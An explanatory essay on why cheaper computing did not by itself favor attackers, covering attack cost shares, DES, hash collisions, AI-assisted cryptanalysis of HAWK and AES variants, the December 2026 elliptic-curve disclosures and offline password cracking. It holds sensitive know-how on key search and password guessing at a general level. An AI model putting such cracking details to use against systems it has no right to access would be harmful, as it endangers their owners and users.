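# Why Cheap Computing Power Did Not by Itself Give Attackers the Advantage in Cybersecurity

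## What an attack is made of, and how cheap computing became

A cyberattack is an attempt to read, change, block or use a computer system against its owner's wishes. Cybersecurity is the work of preventing such attempts and limiting the damage when one succeeds. Attackers and defenders both use computers, and the price of a computation has fallen by a factor of tens of millions since the 1970s. Break-ins did not become cheaper by the same factor, even though computers can guess passwords, break codes and send junk mail. Banks, hospitals and governments moved more of their business onto networks over the same period.

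Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations a party can run on its own, rented or stolen machines. An attacker advantage is a lasting rise in what attackers gain for each dollar they spend, relative to what defenders must spend to prevent those gains. A wave of break-ins that ends once owners repair their machines does not count.

### The steps of an attack

An attack on software usually has five steps. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, which is an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. For example, a program may accept more text than it has room for, a common error that lets the surplus overwrite neighboring memory. The second step is the exploit, a program or procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain some effect, such as running code on another's machine. The attacker then has to reach a victim, meaning a machine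 that runs the faulty software and holds something of value. The fourth step is to act inside the system, for instance by locating the files that matter and taking over accounts with broader permissions. Finally, the attacker collects the gain by selling data, extracting a ransom or, in espionage, getting the documents to someone who can use them.

Some attacks skip steps. A flooding attack, which swamps a website with traffic, doesn't involve breaking into a system. Phishing, in which a deceptive message persuades someone to hand over a password, relies on a human mistake rather than a software error. But even a simple phishing campaign involves many tasks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, an analysis of how automation affects attacks, lists picking targets, writing the messages, stealing the passwords, using them to get in, exploiting that access and laundering the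 proceeds. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) include a support agent to answer victims' questions among the requirements for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

Defenders can intervene at every step. Software makers test programs before release so that attackers have fewer vulnerabilities to find. When a vulnerability comes to light, the maker issues a patch, a change to the software that removes it, but the patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the maker has not yet released a fix, and an n-day if it is public and has a fix that some machines have not installed. Mail filters and firewalls, which block unwanted connections, make victims harder to reach. Limits on what each account may do and staff who watch for odd behavior hinder an intruder who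 is already inside. Backups give victims less reason to pay a ransom, and banks can sometimes stop money from reaching the attacker.

The number of steps in an attack affects whether the attacker or the defender has the easier task. Garg and Dev point out that if one careless click is enough to infect a whole company, the attacker needs to be lucky only once, while the defender has to be right about every employee. If the company requires fresh verification at each stage, the attacker has to succeed several times and the defender needs to catch the intrusion only once. Suppose an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time. The whole attack then works about 33% of the time. A tool that made one step infallible would raise that to about 41%.

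The same logic applies to costs. The bottleneck is the step of an attack whose cost or scarcity limits the number of successful attacks. Golden Gate Institute argues that when a tool automates one step, the cost shifts to the steps that nobody has automated. A gang that can send ten times as many phishing messages may run out of good targets, or fail to hire enough skilled people to exploit the passwords it steals. Making a step cheaper also changes little if it was already cheap. One expert on the institute's panel made this point about state espionage services, which the expert believes lack information about their targets far more often than technical means. This is informed opinion unsupported by measurements, but it can be quantified once the price of computing is known.

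### Four million times cheaper, then cheaper still

The longest price series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He took the speed of a person calculating by hand as the unit of computing power and worked out what each generation of machines cost per unit, spreading the purchase price over the machine's working life. In 2006 dollars, the median cost fell about twelvefold from the machines of the 1970s to those of the 1980s, more than 2,000-fold to the 1990s, and another 150-fold to the years 2000–2006. The total decline was about 4.3 million-fold. Between 1969 and 2005, the average decline was about 40% a year.

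Nordhaus also measured the price of computation in hours of labor, the relevant comparison for anyone choosing between a machine and a person. By that measure, the price fell slightly more over the same decades, by a factor of about 4.8 million.

The ratios are more reliable than the absolute levels. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a copy of the data from an earlier version of the study, includes a warning that the numbers appear to differ by orders of magnitude from other sources. An error of that kind would affect comparisons between decades less if it ran through the whole series.

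Computing kept getting cheaper after 2000, but more slowly. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to processors sold up to 2022 and found that the cost of computation had fallen roughly a hundredfold in 22 years. Their average rates of decline, converted from logarithms, are about 36% a year until 2005, 19% a year until 2015 and only 3% a year after that. The cost of throughput, meaning many tasks done side by side, fell almost a thousandfold, while the cost of finishing a single task quickly fell little more than tenfold. Attacks such as password guessing therefore gained more than those that need a long chain of dependent steps, because guesses can be divided among many processors.

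Graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, kept getting cheaper at a faster rate, about 17% a year after 2015 on Coyle and Hampton's figures. Their descendants now run AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times the work, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and performance on real tasks will often be lower.

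Multiplying Nordhaus's 4.3-million-fold fall in the cost of computing by the further tenfold fall in processor costs from 2005 to 2022 implies that computing became about 40 million times cheaper overall. This estimate is rough because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips. Including graphics chips would make the total larger.

### Who could buy it

Few people could afford a computer in the early 1970s, so users shared large machines through time-sharing systems, which let many people work at once, each from a terminal. An attacker generally needed an account on the machine or a way to reach its terminals. Personal computers such as the Apple I (1976) and the IBM PC (1981) let individuals own a machine instead of sharing one, and run it all night.

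Ownership of small machines also removed a price advantage that governments might have been expected to keep. Large institutions could buy more computing than a hobbyist, but they did not get it at a lower price per unit. Nordhaus compared an IBM supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, to a Dell personal computer from 2004 and found that the supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance.

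The internet then connected these machines and gave attackers access to millions of weakly defended targets, an advantage separate from computing power. Designers of time-sharing systems had worried about security because strangers shared the hardware. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that developers of personal computers wrongly concluded that a machine with one user needed less protection. Criminals also got free computing power by hijacking some of these machines to form botnets, sets of hijacked computers controlled by one operator.

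Cloud services completed the change by letting customers rent machines instead of buying them. Amazon opened its cloud service to the public in 2006, Microsoft in 2010 and Google in 2011. By 2020, according to surveys that Coyle and Hampton cite, 53% of British businesses were buying some cloud services. Anyone with a payment card, even a stolen one, can rent a thousand machines for an afternoon, so the size of a one-off job no longer depends on how many machines the customer owns.

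### What cheaper computing can add to an attack

Let computing make up a share *s* of the cost of an attack, and let computing become *k* times cheaper while everything else stays the same price. The attack now costs

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of what it did before. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first does not move. Even if computing were free, then, attacks per dollar could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*).

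If computing makes up 5% of the cost of a hypothetical attack, free computing cuts the total to 95% of what it was, and the attacker can mount about 5% more attacks for the same money. Even a 40-million-fold fall in the price of computing can't increase the number of attacks by more than that. In another hypothetical attack, where computing makes up 95% of the cost, free computing cuts the total to 5% of what it was, so the attacker can mount twenty times as many attacks for the same money.

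Even the second attacker benefits mostly from the early fall in computing prices. The first hundredfold fall multiplies attacks per dollar by almost 17. The next adds only about 19%, because computing is by then a sixth of the total cost, and the rest goes to people, information and access. The history of prices therefore matters less than it seems to, since these other costs come to limit how many attacks a dollar buys.

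Ordinary businesses faced the same limit. Coyle and Hampton asked whether slower progress in computing explained the weak productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s. They concluded that computing power was not holding firms back, and that the more likely cause lay in human skills and organization, which firms have to build up before computers make them more productive.

The formula assumes that each attack takes a fixed number of hours of labor and a fixed number of operations. If cheap computing lets an attacker replace people with machines, that assumption fails, *s* rises, and the old ceiling no longer applies. The formula also leaves out the defender's response. When the defender can make each attack require more operations, for example by using longer encryption keys, cheaper operations may gain the attacker nothing.

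### The break-in of 1972–1973

Records of the real costs survive for one early attack. Its target was Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a goal from the start. The US Air Force wanted to use Multics at the Pentagon for Secret and Top Secret work on the same machine. The manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined to strengthen it, saying it was secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show otherwise. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), describes how they broke into the Multics machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after rehearsing on another at an Air Force research center in Rome, New York.

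They exploited mistakes in design and programming. In one case, the most privileged part of the system did not properly check what an ordinary user's program passed to it. Finding this mistake took about an hour and no computer time. Another flaw, in the processor itself, let a program bypass a check on its access rights. Identifying it took 60 hours and $150 of computing, and was done partly with a test program that repeatedly attempted forbidden operations and recorded any that succeeded. They also planted a change in the software at MIT, which Honeywell unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon's own machine, so reaching the victim took almost no computing.

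According to the cost table in the reprint that Karger and Schell published in 2002, the exercise took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Finding the flaws took 73 of those hours and $150 of the computer time. Most of the rest went into turning the flaws into convenient, reliable tools. Karger and Schell estimated that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer.

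By the formula, if an hour of work cost $10 (an assumption), computing made up about 38% of the total, and free computing would have allowed at most 1.6 times as many such break-ins for the same money. At $20 an hour the limit drops to 1.3, and counting any of the nine months of learning would lower it further. So even though computer time was expensive then, a four-million-fold fall in its price would still have left this attack costing more than half of what it did. The test is limited as evidence because it covers one system, the officers estimated their hours afterward, and they had the system's published program listings and a spare machine to practice on. But by their account Multics was better protected than its commercial rivals, so it is hard to argue that they picked an easy case.

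### The claim in a strong and a weak form

Cheap computing did sometimes help attackers. Faster machines made it practical to guess passwords by brute force, which means trying every possible password until one works, and botnets brought the cost of sending spam close to zero.

The weak form of the claim is that more computing alone never gave attackers a lasting advantage, because some other step still limited them or because defenders used the same machines to counter them. A single kind of attack would refute this if attackers, with the same people and information, could keep raising their returns just by buying more computing, faster than defenders could respond. The most likely candidate is the AI agent, a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by running tools and reading the results. An agent turns purchased computing into work that used to need a skilled person, a substitution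 that the cost-share formula assumes cannot happen. Garg and Dev expected in 2024 that language models would lower the expertise needed for cybercrime and draw more people into it.

But they expected defenders to use the same tools, and defenders can also use every machine in the price series. A software company can rent the same processors as a criminal and search its own programs for errors before selling them. Golden Gate Institute judges that defenders as a whole spend considerably more than attackers, so methods that reward systematic effort should tend to favor them. The formula also limits defenders, because installing patches and training staff take people's time, which cheaper chips do little to reduce. Defenders benefit most in encryption, where a processor that speeds up the search for a key also lets them use a longer key at no extra cost.

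## Ciphers: why longer keys outran faster machines

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. The scrambling method, or cipher, is usually public, so an attacker who has copied a scrambled message can try one key after another until the output makes sense. This brute-force search takes little skill, so computing makes up almost the whole cost of the attack. In the cost formula, *s* is close to 1, and there is almost no limit to how much attackers can gain from cheaper machines. If cheap computing alone could give attackers a lasting advantage, it should have done so against ciphers.

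### What one more bit costs

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. On average, an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. One more bit doubles the work, and ten more bits multiply it by 1,024. The user already has the key and only has to run the cipher, which a longer key slows down slightly.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), today's most widely used cipher for bulk data, mixes the message with the key in repeated passes called rounds. It runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation from the user, but it multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 2^128, a 39-digit number.

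If computers become a thousand times cheaper, an attacker can try a thousand times as many keys for the same money, but the user can cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the key and still keep nearly all of the savings. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, concluded that nobody should tailor the strength of encryption to the value of the data. Strong encryption costs so little extra that the simplest policy is to use it for everything.

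Cryptographers express a cipher's strength as a security level, which is the amount of work the best known attack requires, measured in bits. In a good symmetric cipher, where sender and receiver share one key, the level equals the key length because nobody knows a better attack than trying every key. Public-key systems let strangers agree on a key over an open line and let anyone check a digital signature. They need longer keys because the mathematical problems they depend on have known shortcuts. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a key of about 3,072 bits to reach a security level of 128 bits. Elliptic-curve systems, which rely on a different problem, need about 256 bits.

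### DES, a standard that kept its key length

Brute force once defeated a major cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted DES in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. IBM, which designed DES, had used 128-bit keys in an earlier cipher, Lucifer, so the short key was a choice rather than a hardware limit.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, objected. In 1977 they published a design for a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. The machine would test every possible key in about 20 hours, and they estimated its price at $20 million.

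The National Bureau of Standards, which was responsible for DES, had already heard that figure at a workshop in September 1976, where several experts thought it much too low. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the other estimates. An earlier workshop had estimated that the machine would cost at least $72 million, be completed in 1990 and have a low probability of success. One participant guessed $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build such a machine. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The 1976 workshop still judged a 56-bit key adequate for business use, but granted that a longer one would be more secure.

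In 1993 Michael Wiener, a researcher at Bell-Northern Research in Canada, published a detailed design for a codebreaking machine that would cost $1 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and used it to win a public codebreaking contest in 56 hours.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time to find a DES key |
|---|---|---|---|
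| 1976 | Earlier workshop's estimate | $72 million or more | about 10 hours |
| 1976 | Most skeptical participant's estimate | $200 million | about a day |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | about 10 hours |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| 1996 | Blaze and colleagues' estimate for custom chips | $300,000 | 3 hours |
| 1998 | EFF's machine, actually built | under $250,000 | about 4.5 days |

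The skeptics may have been closer to the truth about 1976. A machine of Wiener's type as fast as Diffie and Hellman's would have cost about $350,000 in 1993. If prices had been falling tenfold every five years, it would have cost more than $500 million in 1977. The EFF's machine was about thirty times slower for its price than the 1996 estimate, which suggests that paper designs tend to overstate what an attacker can get for the money. Neither error made much difference in the end, because a machine that an expert had expected never to exist was running 22 years later, at roughly an eight-hundredth of the price the expert had given.

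Faster computers defeated DES because its key length stayed fixed. The government had planned to review the standard every five years, and it reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993 without lengthening the key. Banks and manufacturers had built DES into their equipment, and they could not lengthen the key on their own and still communicate with everyone else.

US export rules generally limited mass-market software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which were even easier to break than DES keys. Students at the École Polytechnique in Paris recovered one in a few days using idle time on the school's computers. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 circuit card could do it in five hours, at eight cents per key over the life of the card. In both this case and that of DES, a rule fixed the key length, so defenders could not switch to a longer key, the one easy response they had.

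For new systems, the same group recommended keys of at least 75 bits to resist the best-funded attackers of 1996. By their estimate, a $300 million machine would recover only about five such keys a year, at $19 million each. They recommended 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, because they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, removing about 14 bits of protection over that time. AES, which the government adopted in 2001, uses keys of at least 128 bits.

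### The race in bits per year

The price of computing can be converted into bits. If it falls tenfold every five years, as some participants claimed in 1976, an attacker with a constant budget gains

log₂(10) / 5 ≈ 0.66 bits per year.

AES-128 has 72 more key bits than DES. At 0.66 bits per year, faster computers would take about 108 years to make up that difference. Someone with the EFF's budget could then crack AES-128 by brute force in about 2106, as the EFF did DES in 1998. A 256-bit key would add another 193 years.

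How long the 72 key bits that AES-128 added to DES last against brute-force search depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, an attacker with a fixed budget can search keys 0.67 bits longer each year. Nordhaus's average price decline of 40% a year between 1969 and 2005 gives a similar figure, 0.74 bits, and at that rate the 72 bits last about 98 years. Coyle and Hampton's figure for graphics chips after 2015, 17% a year, gives only 0.27 bits, and the 72 bits last more than 260 years. The 40-million-fold fall in the price of computing since the 1970s comes to about 25 bits in total, while the move from DES to AES-128 added almost three times as many in one step.

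A bigger budget doesn't help attackers much either. An attacker who spends a thousand times as much as the EFF can search keys ten bits longer in the same time, the same gain as 15 years of hardware improvement. Even if the EFF's machine had improved at the tenfold rate until 2026, it would still need about 150 trillion years on average to find one AES-128 key.

A defender can also choose a key length once and keep it for decades, while an attacker has to keep buying faster machines every year. Few other defenses work like this. A password, for instance, can't grow by 72 bits, because somebody has to remember it.

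Attackers responded by bypassing the cipher. The 1976 workshop had already concluded that lost or misused keys would cause more trouble than any analysis of DES. A thief can copy a 256-bit key from a careless user's disk as easily as a 56-bit one.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that brute force is the best attack available. Blaze and colleagues said in 1996 that cryptographers would regard this assumption as rash. Inspecting a cipher cannot show that it has no shortcut, and if somebody finds one, the security level drops at once, regardless of what chips cost.

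### MD5 and SHA-1, where the mathematics came first

Two hash functions show how such a drop happens. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software that signs a document signs its fingerprint, so the signature is also valid for any other document with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision. MD5, designed in 1991, produces 128-bit fingerprints. Because a match between any two files counts, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 attempts rather than 2^128.

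In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced MD5 collisions that had taken about an hour to find on a large IBM computer. The colliding files were nearly meaningless, and some companies kept using MD5. Other researchers then found how to make two files collide even when each began with different text of their choice. In December 2008 a team that included Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens applied this method to certificates, the signed files that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. They ran the search on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for a day or two. A commercial certificate company signed the harmless file, and the signature was also valid on the other, which would have let the team vouch for any website.

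Finding a collision in SHA-1, which produces 160-bit fingerprints, should have taken about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues reduced that to 2^69 in theory. Researchers at Google and at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, produced the first collision in 2017 with about 2^63 computations. That still took 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-chip time, spread over many machines. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin used rented graphics chips to produce a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker can freely choose how each of the two inputs begins, for about $75,000.

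By 2017, mathematical advances had cut about 17 bits from the work of attacking SHA-1, a reduction equal to 25 years of falling hardware prices at the rate above. Cheap machines made the remaining work affordable. Without the mathematical advances, the 2017 search would have been more than 100,000 times as large, and nobody would have attempted it.

Until recently, discoveries like Wang's depended on a few unusually gifted people. An attacker with money could buy graphics chips but could not reliably buy a new idea. That limit protected ciphers as much as key length did, and AI has started to remove it.

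### What $100,000 bought in 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a digital signature method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, was considering HAWK as a future standard for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break both RSA and elliptic curves.

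HAWK relies on the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a convenient description of a lattice, and the public key is another description from which the secret key is hard to recover. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security bits. Whether an attacker could find such a symmetry remained an open question.

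Mythos found a way to do it. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) describes the attack. The attacker first uses the public key alone to compute a second lattice with half as many dimensions as the original. The symmetry appears there as one of the shortest vectors, meaning one of the points closest to the origin, and known search methods can find it. The search is still exponential, but in a much smaller space. The attacker then computes a working secret key from the symmetry.

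For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of an attack fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, and a single server recovered a key in a few hours. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their security levels fell from 150 bits to 108 and from 288 bits to 182.

HAWK-256 lost 26 bits of security, equal to about 39 years of hardware progress at 0.66 bits a year. An attacker would have needed 67 million times as many machines to get the same effect from hardware alone. The work took about 60 hours, and Anthropic estimates that it cost about $100,000 at its list prices for the model. The researcher who supervised it was trained in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Human reviewers had examined HAWK for two years, through two rounds of NIST's competition, without finding the flaw.

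The AES result was smaller. Mythos attacked a version with 7 of the 10 rounds, as academic cryptographers often do to measure a cipher's security margin. The existing attack builds a large table of intermediate results, then repeats its lookups for each of 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, which removes the need to repeat the lookups. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the overall gain was a factor of 200 to 800, equivalent to 11 to 15 years of cheaper hardware.

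This attack puts no real system at risk. The attacker would have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked. The evidence is also weaker than for HAWK, because nobody can run an attack this large to check that it works. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

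These results do break the assumption that buying more computing only makes each trial faster. A party with $100,000 and access to a strong model can now buy work that used to require a rare specialist, and that work can reduce the exponent in the number of trials an attack needs. The gains are unpredictable, however. Against a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices that normally runs 24 rounds, Mythos replaced an attack requiring 2^86 work with one that finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Against SHA-1 and two other widely studied designs, Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, reports that models derived known attacks and found some new ones, including one that recovers keys from a cipher called SpoC.

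Public-key systems are probably at greater risk than ciphers like AES. The designer of a symmetric cipher can combine many messy operations and add rounds if an attack comes too close to breaking it. A public-key system needs a problem with enough structure that someone with the secret can solve it easily, and attackers may be able to exploit the same structure. Cryptographers have found only a handful of suitable problems, and few people have spent their careers on any one of them.

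For HAWK, the timing favored the defense. Nobody had deployed it, and it left NIST's competition on July 29, 2026, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). Doubling its keys would have restored the old security level, but small keys were much of its appeal. Designers can run the same models on their own proposal for the same $100,000 before anyone relies on it, but it is too late to do that for a system that was widely installed twenty years ago.

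### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing, among other reasons, AI companies' reports of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call for a faster move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

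On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organizations should aggressively accelerate the transition. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

In the fullest account, released on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had each discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet traffic relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods, not in anyone's software. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to some lattice papers that Anthropic had published days earlier. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates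 of discovery, the names of the affected algorithms, and the amount of work an attack would take. Without the last two, no outsider can calculate how many bits of security have been lost.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argued from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, noted that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes those curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. The NSA had also accepted a combination of old and new methods that it used to advise against, apparently because that combination is the quickest to install. Since the NSA reported no leap in quantum computers, Valsorda concluded that the attack must run on ordinary computers.

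*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same names would have been on the list with or without a new attack. That is a good objection to the argument from the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA changed its mind about combined methods.

Other evidence is second-hand. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, was broken. Cryptographers can use "broken" to mean that any attack faster than brute force exists, even an impractical one. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed. In posts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the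 problem extends to anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

The 256-bit curves are the most likely candidate on this evidence, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. That the weakness affects public-key systems is more certain, because both the government and the labs recommend replacing them. On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the labs confirmed weaknesses, but not a practical attack.

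A made-up example shows how "urgent" and "not immediate" can both be true. Suppose the discovery reduced a curve's security level from 128 bits to 88, which is still 32 more than DES had. At 0.66 bits a year, an attacker with the EFF's budget would reach that level about 48 years after 1998, in 2046. A government spending a thousand times as much would get there around 2031. The real dates would be later, since one step on an elliptic curve takes more computation than one trial of a DES key. However, somebody could bring them forward by improving the attack, as other researchers did after Wang's work on SHA-1.

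### How long a replacement takes

The remedy already exists. NIST published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, two years before the warning, because of the expected threat from quantum computers. Defenders were lucky that the new standards rely on mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. If the labs had found the same flaws in 2010, defenders would have had no standardized replacement.

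Installing the new methods is the slow part. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* sets out the older US schedule, which required quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems from 2027 and in all such systems by 2035. A presidential order of June 22, 2026 sped up the federal transition, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) put the order into effect two days later. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies are rich, technically skilled and fully informed about the flaw, so most other organizations will probably take longer.

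Earlier replacements were slow too. Certificate companies were still signing with MD5 four years after Wang's collisions. In 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. That deadline falls 25 years after the first serious attack on it. Some devices never change. The NSA warns that the code that checks whether a device's built-in software is genuine may be difficult or impossible to update, and the owner may have to buy new hardware.

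Changing a cipher is harder than patching a program in two other ways. First, both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and a forger can use the old signatures as long as a computer still accepts them. Valsorda says authentication becomes safe only when the last vulnerable key is gone. Second, the change doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, such as a medical file sent in 2020 under a weak key. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read once they can.

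The 108-year margin therefore applies only against known algorithms. It seems intact for AES, because the best new attack leaves three of the cipher's ten rounds untouched. The margin for the public-key systems in the December warning depends on how soon others repeat the discovery. Two companies independently found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that a third could do so before 2035. Both have restricted access to their findings but acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

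## Passwords: the one secret that could not grow longer

Unlike an encryption key, a password has to be short enough to remember. To be as hard to guess as a 128-bit key, a password would need 28 random lowercase letters, and most people choose a word or a name instead. Attempts to change this have mostly failed. *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, 2020) cites research showing that rules requiring digits or capital letters rarely make passwords much stronger and sometimes make them weaker. Meanwhile, cheaper computing has made each guess cheaper. Passwords are therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that cheap computing alone never gave attackers a lasting advantage.

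### Online and offline guessing

Some early computers kept everyone's passwords in an ordinary file. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes how a software error on a shared computer at MIT in the early 1960s printed the whole file on every terminal where somebody logged in. A well-run server instead keeps only a hash of each password, a fingerprint that is hard to turn back into the password. When a user logs in, the server hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored hash.

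Online guessing means trying passwords on the login page, where the server can slow down or lock out anyone who gets too many wrong, so a faster computer doesn't help. But an attacker can still try the most common password once on each of a million accounts without triggering a lock, and it opens about 1% of them.

Offline guessing starts with a stolen file of password hashes. The attacker hashes one candidate password after another on private machines and looks for a match. No server counts the attempts, so the only limit is the cost of computing. Faster processors speed up the guessing, but they don't give the attacker a way to steal the file.

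Servers also add a salt, a random number that they mix into each password before hashing and store beside the hash. Without salts, one computation tests a guess against every account in the file, and an attacker can hash a whole dictionary in advance. If every account has its own salt, the attacker has to repeat the work for each account.

### Two early studies of what people choose

Robert Morris and Ken Thompson worked on the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories. Their first hash function took 1.25 milliseconds to run on a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, so an attacker could test 800 passwords a second. Trying every string of six lowercase letters would take 107 hours.

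"Password Security: A Case History" (1979) examined 3,289 passwords from users who had been free to choose anything. More than 500 had three characters or fewer. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the passwords, and adding those short enough to find by trying every combination brought the total to 86%.

One computer center tried assigning random passwords of eight letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years, but the random number generator could produce only a small fraction of them. A friendly attacker tried every password it could produce in about a minute.

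Morris and Thompson responded by making each guess slower. They built a new hash from the DES cipher, repeated 25 times, and added a salt with 4,096 possible values. They also altered the cipher slightly for each salt so attackers could not use commercial DES chips, which would have made guessing about a thousand times faster.

On a MicroVAX II, a 1980s computer, the new hash took about 280 milliseconds, so checking a 250,000-word dictionary against a single account took more than 19 hours. Klein's *Foiling the Cracker*, presented at a security workshop in August 1990, reports that faster workstations and better programs had since cut the time per guess to less than a millisecond.

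Daniel Klein asked friends and acquaintances in the United States and Britain to send him their password files, and tested 13,797 accounts on four workstations. He tried account names, about 63,000 words from sources including the Bible and lists of asteroids, and variations such as reversed words or a zero in place of the letter *o*. He cracked 3,340 passwords, or 24.2%. Guesses based on the user's name or account name found 368 of them in the first 15 minutes. He had cracked 21% of the passwords by the end of the first week. The remaining tests, which brought the total to nearly 12 months of processor time, added only about three percentage points.

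Morris and Thompson counted every short string as found, while Klein mostly tried words and names, so the drop from 86% to 24% doesn't show that people had learned to choose better passwords. Klein's result does show how quickly extra computing yields less once the popular passwords have been guessed.

Klein recommended building a password from the initials of a phrase. Trying every such password of seven mixed-case letters would have taken 32 years at 1,000 guesses a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a current gaming graphics card, makes about 7.9 billion guesses a second against the same Unix hash and would finish the search in just over two minutes. The hash's designers had fixed the number of repetitions at 25, which became too few as machines got faster, just as the fixed key length of DES became too short.

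### Making every guess expensive

The hash function bcrypt, introduced in 1999, has a setting that controls how many times it repeats its computation. Raising the setting by one doubles the repetitions, and so doubles the work of both a login and a guess. A delay of a tenth of a second per hash hardly affects someone who logs in once a day, but it greatly slows an attacker who needs billions of guesses.

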